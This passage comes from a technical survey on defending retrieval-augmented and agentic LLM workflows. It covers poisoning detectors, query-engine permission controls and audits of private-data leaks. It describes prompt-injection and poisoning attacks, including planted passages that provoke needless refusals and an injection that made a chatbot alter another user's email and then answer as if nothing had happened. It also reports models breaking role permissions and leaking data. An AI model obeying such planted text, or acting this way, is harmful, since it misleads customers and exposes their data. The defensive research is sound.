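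The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the documents. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier that Meta released in 2024, flagged 69 per cent of the harmless passages in Rai's test, many of them ordinary how-to text. Jin and colleagues found that Prompt Guard flagged 0.3 per cent of clean documents in a collection of scientific abstracts and 57.5 per cent in one drawn from Wikipedia. A refund policy also contains many instructions, such as "return the item within 30 days", so a shop would have to measure the rate on its own documents before trusting a published figure.

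The second version of Prompt Guard makes the opposite error. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it raised no false alarms and caught most of the fixed override instructions, but it missed almost all of the model-written attacks, the only ones that often survived the pipeline. They then trained it further on attacked and clean documents from 104 queries. The retrained classifier scored 96.9 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When only one document in ten carried an attack, 29 per cent of its alarms were false because clean documents were so much more common. Yin and colleagues conclude that these attacks are easy to detect, but they split the training and test data by query, so their results do not show how the classifier would handle an attack in a new style.

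### Checks that compare passages

A false passage may look harmless by itself but stand out beside other passages. ReliabilityRAG, which Jin and colleagues describe as a rival method, tests whether the passages agree. It has a model answer the question from each passage separately, then looks for answers that don't fit the rest. This check can catch one false refund rule among four correct ones. If planted passages fill the model's input, as they did in the undefended PoisonedRAG runs, they agree with one another, and the program has to fetch extra passages to find any disagreement. It also has to repeat the work for every question.

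CleanBase turns the agreement among planted passages into evidence against them. Attackers who aim several documents at one question tend to write similar texts, and the program searches the whole database for such groups before anyone asks anything:

1. It computes an embedding for each document and links the document to the ten most similar ones.
2. It samples half of the links, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their similarity scores, and removes every link that does not exceed the mean by more than 2.5 standard deviations. If the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, only links above 0.75 would remain.
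3. It flags every document that belongs to a group of at least three in which each is linked to all the others.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six databases with nine attacks, all of which they call prompt injection, although the PoisonedRAG attacks plant falsehoods. CleanBase missed 5.7 per cent of the PoisonedRAG passages written without access to the retriever, and 34.2 per cent of those tuned with full access to it. It missed at most 2 per cent of passages from the five attacks that plant plain instructions. DataSentinel, a detector that judges each document separately, missed over 97 per cent of both kinds of PoisonedRAG passage. On one database, removing the flagged documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97 to 6 per cent.

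CleanBase flagged under 2 per cent of sound documents on average, but in the database of 2.68 million, the rate of 1.8 per cent meant about 48,000 were flagged. Jin and colleagues found that this hardly affected the answers, because other documents contained the same facts. But a shop may have only one page with the rule for faulty goods. It may also keep near-identical policies for kettles, toasters and irons, which could form the kind of group that CleanBase removes. The method is meant for attacks that plant several documents, because a single document does not form a group.

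In the same study, TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages at query time, reduced the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack from 88 to 1 per cent on the database of 2.68 million documents. Jin and colleagues object that such filters slow down every query and often make the answers worse. The choice between filtering at query time and scanning the documents overnight depends partly on how often the documents change, since an overnight scan misses any document added the next morning.

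### Keeping only the relevant sentences

MINE does not try to recognise attacks. It keeps the parts of the retrieved text that bear on the question and discards the rest, on the assumption that a planted instruction will usually be about something else. The program splits the text into spans of at least 50 characters, computes an embedding for each, and gives all of them equal weight. Over 20 rounds it adjusts the weights to increase this score:

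score = −½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 V

Here s is the cosine similarity, a measure of closeness, between the question's embedding and the weighted average of the spans' embeddings. V is the weighted average of the spans' squared distances from that average. The first term rewards relevance and rises from 0.22 to 0.51 as s goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The second term penalises a selection whose spans are about different things. The model receives the five spans with the highest weights, or forty for a long text, in descending order.

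Phan and colleagues compared MINE with four prompt-only defences and three external checks on 694 questions. They tested each question with a short text and with a longer version of about 4,000 words. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-70B over five styles of injection, and includes only two of the four prompt-only defences.

| Defence | Correct, short text | Injection obeyed, short text | Correct, long text | Injection obeyed, long text |
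|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 29.9% | 75.5% |
| Prompt: mark off the retrieved text (Spotlight) | 45.2% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 58.0% |
| Prompt: repeat the question after the text (Sandwich) | 68.2% | 29.4% | 69.9% | 25.5% |
| Cluster similar passages (RAGDefender) | 37.4% | 52.3% | 23.4% | 81.0% |
| Rerun without the user's task (MELON) | 30.2% | 14.2% | 22.7% | 11.5% |
| Trained detector (INDIRECT-PIA) | 69.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
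| Select relevant spans (MINE) | 91.9% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% |

MELON measures the influence of the retrieved text by running the model a second time with the user's task masked. If the model behaves the same way as before, the behaviour must have come from the text. This stopped most injections, but the model gave fewer correct answers than with no defence. The trained detector stopped every injection in the table, but 28 to 31 per cent of questions still did not get a correct answer. It did worst on injections written as a natural change of subject, where the model answered only 4 per cent of the short-text questions correctly. If Phan and colleagues had counted only obeyed injections, the detector would look better than MINE.

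Much of MINE's protection comes from shortening the text. Keeping the five spans closest to the question, with no penalty for spread, reduced obeyed injections on short texts from 70.5 to 7.6 per cent, with 84.3 per cent of answers correct. The full method reduced obeyed injections to 0.6 per cent and raised correct answers to 91.9 per cent. On clean text, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5 to 92.2 per cent. A question with a long, clean text took 0.78 seconds in total, compared with 1.13 seconds with Sandwich, because the model had less text to process.

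Of the prompt-only defences, repeating the question worked far better than no defence. Reminding the model not to follow instructions in the data was much less effective on long texts, where the model obeyed 81 per cent of injections, compared with 43 per cent on short texts. In the test with tool calls, the same reminder lowered the share of runs that used the attacker's tool only from 96.5 to 92.6 per cent. Repeating the question lowered it to 12 per cent, though more than a fifth of runs with that defence broke the required format. With MINE, the share was 2 per cent.

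The experiments favour MINE in one respect, because typical injections asked for something unrelated, such as an advertisement for shoes. The line in the supplier's leaflet is about refunds, so a program that selects text about refunds is less likely to drop it. A false refund rule is even harder to filter out because, as Phan and colleagues point out, planted falsehoods are written to match the topic of the question. MINE might well put one first. Filters in general do worse against attackers who adapt to them. When attackers adapted to MINE, the share of injections obeyed on long texts rose from 0.4 to 23.2 per cent.

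### A small model as a gate

Ghadamyari and Habibi tested a type of judge that needs less computation, called a decision model. It takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and scores each answer without writing any text. They used one, Kev-4B, to judge whether each retrieved page instructs an AI and whether it is filler or written to mislead. The program drops a page whose score is too high. They used Kev-4B as released, without further training, and used Llama-3.1-8B to write the answers.

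Each row from the third onwards also includes the published mitigations: removing hidden elements, cleaning up odd characters and telling the model to cite a source for every sentence. The harmless pages used to measure the false-alarm rates all contained instructions for human readers.

| Configuration | Injection succeeds | False alarms | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.9% | n/a | not reported |
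| Warning in the prompt | 27.9% | n/a | 87.3% |
| Warning and published mitigations | 13.6% | n/a | 85.6% |
| The same, with the gate | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| The same, with a stricter gate | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

The warning not to follow instructions in the retrieved text prevented only about one injection in ten. Adding the gate to the other mitigations more than halved the number of injections that still succeeded. The gate took 76 milliseconds per page and cost about 1.5 cents per thousand pages, while the large judge took over a second and cost roughly ten times as much. The gate wrongly flagged 4 of 186 pages, but those pages were written from only eight templates, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice as high.

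The large judge caught almost everything, but the planted instructions sometimes influenced it too. It repeated the marker they asked for in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages. In the answering role, with only the warning in its prompt, Llama-3.3-70B followed 57.4 per cent of the injections, twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because it is better at following instructions in general.

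A second experiment, on misleading content, showed that the position of the gate matters. For each of 200 questions, Ghadamyari and Habibi mixed ten genuine passages with twenty model-written clickbait pages, and a keyword retriever chose ten of the thirty. Without a gate, 92 per cent of the chosen passages were fake, and the share of correct answers fell from 84 to 28 per cent.

When the gate checked the ten retrieved pages and removed those that failed, only 2.5 per cent of the remaining pages were fake, but accuracy was even lower, at 23 per cent. The model had less than one page per question left. When the gate screened the whole pool before the retriever chose its ten, accuracy was 83 per cent, but this took three gate calls for every page the model read. A LlamaIndex postprocessor that only removes passages also filters after retrieval, so it can leave the model with too few unless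 the developer has the retriever fetch many more than the model needs.

The gate detected clickbait, which has a distinctive style, and scored 96 per cent of the fake pages above 0.7 but only 1.2 per cent of the genuine ones. A doctored refund policy written in the shop's usual dry prose would contain far fewer stylistic cues. Comparing it with a trusted copy, as Singh and Pawar compared planted numbers with reference values, seems a better check.

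### Planted passages that cause refusals

A planted passage can also stop the workflow from answering. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied passages that make a harmless question look risky, so that a model with safety training declines to answer it. Like a planted falsehood, such a passage can work without containing an instruction. In the shop, the draft node would read the passage along with the refund policy and tell the customer that it cannot discuss the kettle.

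They planted one passage per question in three collections, with 200 questions each, and tested nine answering models. An attack counted as successful if the model refused or abstained on a question it could answer without the attack. GPT-5.2 refused 76.3, 68.5 and 94.5 per cent of the questions in the three collections. Where they measured retrieval separately, the planted passage had reached GPT-5.2 for 82.4, 70.6 and 100 per cent of questions, so the model nearly always refused once it received the passage.

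Screening for injections made little difference in most cases. Li and colleagues ran Prompt-Guard-86M on every new document before indexing it, but the refusal rate still averaged 62.1 per cent across all nine models and three collections. Against an older attack with an explicit demand, the same screening cut GPT-5.2's refusal rate on one collection from 87.7 per cent to zero. A plausibility check on new documents let 96.3 per cent of the planted passages through. Reranking did not reliably protect against the attack either, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. One reranker raised the refusal rate on the first collection from 76.3 to 89.8 per cent.

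The planted passages also worked on models other than the one used to prepare them. Passages prepared with Llama-3-8B made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3 per cent of the questions in that collection. Li and colleagues attribute this to different developers training their models to refuse on similar grounds. If they are right, a fallback model from another company would help less than it appears to, just as a second reviewer given the same passages adds little.

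A test that counts only false refunds and obeyed instructions would count such a refusal as a success, so the test must also count safe completions. The shop could have its routing function send the case to a person when the draft contains a refusal. That person would see both the customer's email and the passage that caused the refusal.

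## Query engines and checks on generated queries

The shop cannot review a model's queries in advance, as it can its policy documents before indexing them. In the refund workflow, one such query determines which rows of the customer database the later nodes read.

### From a question to rows

A query engine for databases calls a model twice, once to write the SQL and once to turn the returned rows into an answer. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, traced these steps in a chatbot built with LangChain. The first prompt, built from a template, contains the question, the table and column names, and instructions that include a limit on the number of rows to request. The program stops the model once the query is written, because the model would otherwise go on to invent the result. The program then runs the query, adds the rows to the same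 prompt, and calls the model again.

For larger databases, LlamaIndex can first search an index of table descriptions, so the model sees only the relevant tables. It can also fetch sample rows and column values to help the model write the query, so text stored in the database can influence the query as well as the answer.

A document search can similarly use a metadata filter, such as "product: kettle", to limit which passages the program compares with the question. If a model writes the filter, omitting a condition has the same effect as omitting one from a SQL query.

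One request can lead to several queries. A routing engine uses a model to choose one or more engines to take the question. Another kind of engine uses a model to split the question into sub-questions. If a customer asks whether the kettle is still covered, how the shop took payment and whether it refunded the last one, the engine might run one policy search and three database queries. If each database query had an independent 2 per cent chance of omitting the customer number, at least one would omit it in 5.9 per cent of such requests.

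In a reasoning loop, the model decides how many queries to run. Pedro and colleagues planted text in a database that made such a chatbot change another user's email address, then run a second query to answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The attack needs two queries, so it failed on the chatbot version limited to one. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) argues that ordinary database security does not account for this repeated exchange between model and database, because it is designed around the database as a closed system for running queries. None of the experiments below measures how the risk of a leak grows with the number of queries.

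### An instruction to read only one customer's rows

Suppose customer 212 asks whether other buyers have had the same trouble with this kettle. The model writes a sensible query for that question:

`SELECT name, address, complaint FROM orders WHERE product = 'kettle'`

The database returns 60 rows about 60 customers. The draft node now receives their names and addresses, and the checkpoints store them, even though nobody attacked the shop.

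The prompt-only defence is an instruction that every query must be limited to customer 212. Pedro and colleagues tested a similar instruction on a job-advertisement site, using GPT-3.5 and repeating each attack 30 times. When a user asked for someone else's email address, the model added the user's own number as a condition and the query returned nothing, but the model dropped the condition every time the user claimed to be the other person. An instruction never to change data also failed every time against a message containing a made-up record of the model having already obeyed. GPT-3.5 is now more than three years old, so these success rates are no guide to current models.

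Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested newer models without an attacker. They gave 53 databases plausible user roles, such as sales analyst, and put each role's permissions in the prompt. The model had to answer permitted questions and refuse the others. The 21,502 cases, each pairing a question with a role, were drawn from three public test collections. The table shows the share of all cases, including those where the question was permitted, in which a model broke the rules.

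| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| *Share of questions the role forbids* | 47% | 65% | 76% |

Snowflake's specialised SQL model hardly ever refused, so its violation rate is close to the share of forbidden questions. The better general models followed the permissions most of the time, but did worse on the larger and more complex databases of BIRD and LiveSQLBench. Violations also became more common as queries joined more tables.

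These rules concerned tables, columns and operations, whereas the shop needs a rule about rows. Fei and Yang tested row rules in a smaller trial with 298 cases from five databases. GPT-5 broke them in 2.2 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8 per cent, against 26 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and Claude also refused permitted questions in 9 to 10 per cent of cases. Models released since then may do better, but even a 2 per cent rate would mean about 20 violations per thousand such requests.

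Hiding the forbidden columns from the model raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD from 12.7 to 26.8 per cent. About two thirds of the increase came from questions that the model should have refused but answered from permitted columns, which gives a wrong answer without exposing forbidden data. In the rest, the model correctly guessed the names of hidden columns. Training two open models to refuse led to wrongful refusals. One of them, Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, broke the rules in 5.6 per cent of Spider cases instead of 50.4, but it wrongly refused 20 per cent.

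### A second model as the check

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. In the first, a single model writes the query and decides whether to allow it. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it. Both were tested on Spider and BIRD, with four levels of access per database. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini in both roles. The miss rate is the share of forbidden questions allowed through, and the last column is the share of refusals that were correct.

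| Collection and prompt | Design | Miss rate | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, no examples | One model | 29.2% | 91.2% |
| Spider, no examples | With checker | 13.8% | 89.3% |
| BIRD, no examples | One model | 23.8% | 64.9% |
| BIRD, no examples | With checker | 5.3% | 77.5% |
| BIRD, with examples | One model | 27.4% | 84.2% |
| BIRD, with examples | With checker | 37.7% | 85.5% |

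The checker did consistently better only for prompts without worked examples, although Klisura and colleagues conclude that it does so in general. It also did worse with long policies. On BIRD, its F1 score for refusals, which combines the two measures in the table, fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

An ordinary program may suit this check better than a model. Both research teams marked the models' answers with programs that compare the tables and columns in a query with a list of permissions. A business could run such a program on every generated query, and its accuracy should not fall as the list grows. Neither team measured how well this works as a defence.

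### Controls that do not depend on what the model writes

The following table applies five controls to the question about other buyers.

| Control | Effect on the question | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | All 60 rows come back | Any leak |
| Row-level permissions tied to the login | Only customer 212's rows come back | A wrong query about the customer's own orders |
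| Parsing against permitted tables, columns and operations | The program rejects the query if it may not read addresses | Other customers' rows in permitted columns |
| Limit of 50 rows, enforced in code | 50 rows come back | A leak of up to 50 records |
| Permission filter before vector search | A search of past complaints covers only customer 212's | False or hostile text in permitted passages |

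Row-level permissions fit this case best. The database adds the condition on the customer number to every query, whatever the model wrote. Code has to take that number from the login. If the model supplies it, a customer who claims to be someone else may again get access to that person's data.

Pedro and colleagues obtained the same effect with a parser that replaces each protected table in the generated query with a smaller one containing only the current user's rows. This replacement took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped the attacks that read other people's data. Making the account read-only stopped the attacks that changed data. Neither control stopped stored text from changing the chatbot's answer, so they used a second model to inspect the returned rows before the first model saw them. This inspection added about 0.4 seconds. They report which attacks each defence stopped, but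 no miss or false-alarm rates.

They also tried fetching the user's data with fixed code before the conversation starts, so that no model has to write a query for it. The refund workflow could fetch order 4471 this way. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that developers then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

A parser that checks only names would pass a version of the kettle query that omits the address column but still covers all 60 customers. To prevent this, the parser must also check or rewrite the query's conditions. A user who isn't allowed to see salaries might also get around the parser by calculating them from permitted columns for hourly wages and hours worked. Fei and Yang leave this problem to future work.

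The row limit in the LangChain template is only an instruction, which the model may not follow, but code can enforce a limit. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that returns at most 50 rows by default and shows the model only three when it evaluates its own query. A limit reduces the size of a leak, but a single row can still contain someone's address or a total over all customers. A limit can also cause errors if a later node counts the returned rows and uses 50 as the full count.

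The same system opens its database connection in read-only mode. An account without write permission is safer, because it does not depend on each program opening the connection correctly. Even a permitted query can overload a server. For this reason, the *Security* documentation for Django SQL Dashboard, a tool that lets people run their own SQL, recommends a read-only copy of the database and a time limit on each query.

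Some workflows need to write to the database, for instance to record a refund. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) examined SQL that models wrote after receiving the database's rules as text. For one rule, the queries averaged 153 words, compared with 16 when the prompt did not mention the rules. Several contained unfilled placeholders that would have corrupted the data without warning. The paper argues for keeping such rules in the database. In the shop, the database could reject any refund larger than the purchase price.

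### Security notices about query engines

Without these controls, a user's input can become a command to the database, a fault called SQL injection. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-12* (January 2024), an entry in a public database of software faults, reports it in five LlamaIndex components up to version 0.9.34. An ordinary English request to delete a table could be enough to trigger it. Upgraded components still need restricted accounts because they are designed to run generated SQL. The reference page for one of them, LlamaIndex's *NL SQL table*, still carries the same warning as the text-to-SQL guide. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same class of fault in chatbots whose database connection is allowed to reach every table and run any statement.

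Some systems also run model-written Python to process the rows a query returns. Database permissions do not cover what that code does on the server, so the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) says the code must run in a sandbox. The survey also recommends letting people review and override generated queries in critical uses such as finance.

### Permissions in document search

Vector search ranks passages by how close they are to the question, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), search without a permission check returned another organisation's data in 98 to 100 per cent of test queries on a shared system. The shop would face the same problem if it indexed past complaints alongside its refund policy.

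*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three remedies. A filter can exclude forbidden passages during the search, using permissions stored with each passage, but changing the policy then requires updating every passage. A filter after the search is the easiest to build and the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden text and a single fault lets it reach the model. Like the gate that Ghadamyari and Habibi placed after retrieval, it can also leave too little text for the model to use. For example, customer 212's own complaint might rank eleventh, behind ten that the filter removes. Separate indexes for each group isolate data most strongly, but they require duplicating documents that several groups may read.

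*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise that groups passages by who may see them and copies some between groups, within a fixed storage budget.

There is little measured evidence for early filters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries with typical bugs in a filter written in application code, and two of them (0.2 per cent) leaked data. None did when PostgreSQL, a widely used database, filtered the rows itself. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites this result as evidence of a sharp divide between fixed permission checks and filters that rely on a model's judgement. But a difference of two leaks could be chance, and the rate depends on which bugs the simulation included. The simulation also compared two places to run a fixed filter, not a fixed filter with a learned one. The survey's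 other example is more relevant because it compares a filter that used AI to judge access by role with a simple fixed filter. Over 389 queries, the AI filter had an F1 score of 0.89, while the fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that permission checks commonly make retrieval slower or less useful. It also describes a system for searching linked records that checks permission at every link, because a permitted record can link to a forbidden one.

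### Harm from permitted queries

Fei and Yang point out that when a database rejects a forbidden query, the data is safe but the request remains unresolved. The routing function could send the customer's request back for a new query, with the same kind of limit as on redrafting.

Row-level permissions can fail less visibly. If the model queries the wrong customer's records, the database may return an empty result instead of an error, and the draft node may treat the order as nonexistent. A permitted query can also be wrong, for example by fetching the order for the customer's previous kettle instead of the broken one. Code can catch that mistake by comparing the order number in the result with the one in the email.

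Hostile text in a permitted row passes all five controls. Suppose the delivery note on order 4471 contains an instruction to double the refund. The row belongs to customer 212, and the query that fetches it is correct. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* explains why the usual remedy for SQL injection does not help here. A database follows a strict grammar, so a program can mark user input as data and the database will not run it as a command, but a language model does not strictly separate instructions from data. The read-only account does not prevent the loss either, because the send node pays through a different system. The check on the refund amount just before the payment can still prevent it.

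## Audits of where sensitive data travels during a run

Even with row-level permissions, the customer's own address and phone number enter the shared state along with order 4471. From there they can pass into the draft, the reviewer's context, the arguments of the email tool, a log and several checkpoints. Researchers trace such data by recording complete runs and searching the records for fields the task didn't require. These audits show where data went but not whether anyone misused it, and the leak rates they report depend heavily on what the auditors count as a leak.

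### A benchmark with seven channels

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each scenario, the agents receive a task and a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two specialists rated every field, and a field was permitted only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Any other field counts as a leak wherever it appears. By this rule, the refund workflow leaks when its query node passes on the customer's phone number, because deciding whether to refund the kettle doesn't require it.

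The benchmark distinguishes seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured the final output, messages and shared memory at scale. They took a smaller sample of tool arguments and logs, and covered tool results and files only in a demonstration. Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates to a worker. The researchers excluded 21 records with timeouts or gaps, leaving 4,979 paired run records.

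| Channel | Leaks with one agent | Leaks with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | n/a | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | n/a | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Two agents produced a cleaner final output than one, but total exposure was 1.6 times as high. Part of that increase comes from the counting rule, because passing all 29 fields to a second agent counts as a leak, while holding them in a single agent's context does not. The cleaner output may not come from dividing the work either, since El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator received more structured instructions, which could have made its answers shorter.

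To find leaks, a program first searched for planted markers and for known formats such as card numbers. A separate model then judged whether the remaining text paraphrased a private field. In tests, this model missed about 7 per cent of leaks, so El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds. But the detection procedure also flagged about 5 per cent of clean segments, and these false alarms accumulate over a run. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the rates. The claim that 82 per cent of leaks were paraphrases is less well supported, because the counts behind it add up to only 226 leaks, although about 3,400 runs leaked.

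### Leaks behind a clean output

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that in 2,076 of 4,979 runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a forbidden field. They say that an audit of final outputs alone misses 41.7 per cent of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those without any leak. Of the roughly 3,430 runs that leaked anywhere, an output audit would miss about 60 per cent.

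The share differs between models. The last column below follows from the published rates.

| Model | Output leaks | Messages leak | Clean output, internal leak | Leaking runs an output audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
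| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

A developer who compared only outputs would prefer GPT-4o to Llama, although GPT-4o leaked more often in messages. The output was clean despite an internal leak in 62.4 per cent of healthcare runs and 24.6 per cent of corporate runs.

Shared memory added no runs to the total that leaked, because every run that leaked there also leaked in a message or the output. Checking messages alone would have caught almost every leaking run in this two-agent design. In a LangGraph workflow, the shared state carries most of what nodes pass to one another, so a developer cannot separate messages from shared memory as easily.

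### Runs with and without an attacker

In a separate sample of attack-free runs on four frameworks, messages between agents leaked in 28 to 35 per cent of cases, about half the overall rate of 68.8 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks included in half of the 1,000 scenarios, but their own breakdown shows similar leak rates with and without attacks. In the main runs, messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of cases without an attack, 70.6 per cent of those where an attacker tampered with outside information such as web pages, and 66.3 per cent of those where the attacker controlled a tool or an agent. The framework sample came from integration tests, so differences in tasks or set-up may explain its lower rates.

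An attack counts as successful if any private field leaks through any channel. The reported success rate is 79.9 per cent, but at least 69 per cent of runs without an attacker also leaked a private field, so most of the successes might have occurred anyway. The success rate is also a poor measure of how much damage an attack does, because it gives equal weight to a phone number in an internal message and a medical record sent to the attacker.

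### Defences at the output and between agents

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared defences on a smaller set of attack-free scenarios, which they chose because the tasks were likely to lead agents to disclose data. That choice may be why outputs leaked more than internal channels in this comparison, the reverse of the main result.

| Defence | Output leaks | Internal leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
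| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard (safety classifier) | 6% | 30% |
| Prompt Guard (injection classifier) | 8% | 29% |

The output filter could not have reduced internal leaks, because it does not check messages between agents or memory entries. The privacy instruction, a prompt-only defence, more than halved the leaks in the text meant for the user but hardly changed what the agents told each other. A model may treat messages to other agents as private workspace, much as it treats its own notes. Prompt Guard's result is harder to interpret, since these scenarios contained no injections for it to detect.

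They then built an interceptor, an external check that masks private fields in messages and memory writes unless they are on the permitted list for that channel. They tested it with CrewAI and LangChain on 120 scenarios, a third of which involved no attack. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while output leaks stayed at about 8 per cent. Task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly in scenarios where one agent legitimately needed data that another had. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that loss is 1.2 to 8.2 percentage points. In 50 other scenarios, settings that stopped agents sharing any sensitive data reduced task success to between 35 and 65 per cent.

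The interceptor used the benchmark's lists of private and permitted fields. A shop would have to write its own lists, which is manageable for database columns. For example, the draft node needs the price, the purchase date and the complaint, but not the phone number. Free text is harder, because a customer explaining why a broken kettle matters may mention an illness that no list covers.

### Tool arguments and logs

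In the smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and up to 86 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. Logs exposed such data even more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74 per cent for tool arguments and 85 per cent for logs, because the logs recorded the model's written reasoning about data that it then did not send. In over 65 per cent of scenarios for every model, private data leaked through a tool argument or a log but not through the final output.

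Tool arguments may go to another company, so they deserve more concern than messages inside the workflow. If the send node passes the customer's full record to an outside email service along with the reply, the data has left the shop even if the reply contains none of it. Arcjet's check on the recipient and message body, described earlier, would need to cover every argument to prevent this.

### Private data in written reasoning

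If a developer appends a model's full reply, including its written reasoning, to LangGraph's message list, LangGraph saves that text in its checkpoints, and later nodes may read it.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested whether models keep private data out of their reasoning traces. They invented eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, and 20 user profiles with 26 fields each, then asked the models whether they should share a particular field. The prompt told the models to write placeholders instead of real values while reasoning. Most of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 5 per cent. Depending on the model, 19 to 78 per cent of traces contained real private data. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, then continued to reason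 inside its answer and wrote that the user was 41.

Green and colleagues also forced three models to reason for a set length by inserting phrases such as "But, wait" whenever a model was about to stop early. When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without inappropriate data rose by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but the share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also withheld data that the task required more often. Longer reasoning therefore seems to have made the models more cautious in general instead of better at judging which data to share, although the inserted phrases may themselves have encouraged the models to reconsider. Replacing the private data in existing traces with placeholders made the agents less useful, so the models were apparently relying on the real values.

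Later tests had similar results. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), four models revealed a sensitive conclusion in 81.4 per cent of final answers with reasoning switched on, down from 89.4 per cent without it, but some reasoning traces contained the conclusion when the answer did not. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answer but often did in the reasoning summary that Google's interface returns. Showing only a summary of the reasoning is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

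*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that, across four families of models, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies leaked protected records only in the reasoning. When Qwen3 8B reasoned first, leaks in its answers fell from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. An audit of answers alone would count Qwen3's change as an improvement, which it may be if the developer deletes the reasoning immediately.

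### What an attacker can recover

Private data in a trace or a tool argument harms someone only if it reaches a person who should not have it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures internal exposure separately from recoverable leakage. Internal exposure covers the private items that the system selects for a task, and recoverable leakage covers those that an attacker can read from whatever the system reveals. The system can select a private item for a task without revealing it to an attacker.

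Each of four small test systems received 30 extraction requests. This test was repeated five times and used five models, including GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. Two systems drew on memories of earlier interactions, one retrieved documents, and one called a tool. The attacker saw either the arguments sent to the tool or the result the tool echoed back. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Source and request | Some private data recovered | All selected items recovered |
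|---|---|---|
| Memory, extraction request | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, extraction request | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool arguments, extraction request | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Echoed tool results, extraction request | 37–100% | 36–100% |
| Tool arguments, ordinary request | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Echoed tool results, ordinary request | 0–7% | 0–7% |

The memory result was identical for every model in every repetition, which suggests that it depended more on the design of the test systems than on the models. In the tool system, leakage almost disappeared when private data was no longer requested. This result is not directly comparable with the 62 to 86 per cent that El Yagoubi and colleagues found in tool arguments. Huang and colleagues looked for a few specific items in a simple task, whereas El Yagoubi and colleagues counted any of some 26 unnecessary fields in a task that involved handling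 the whole record.

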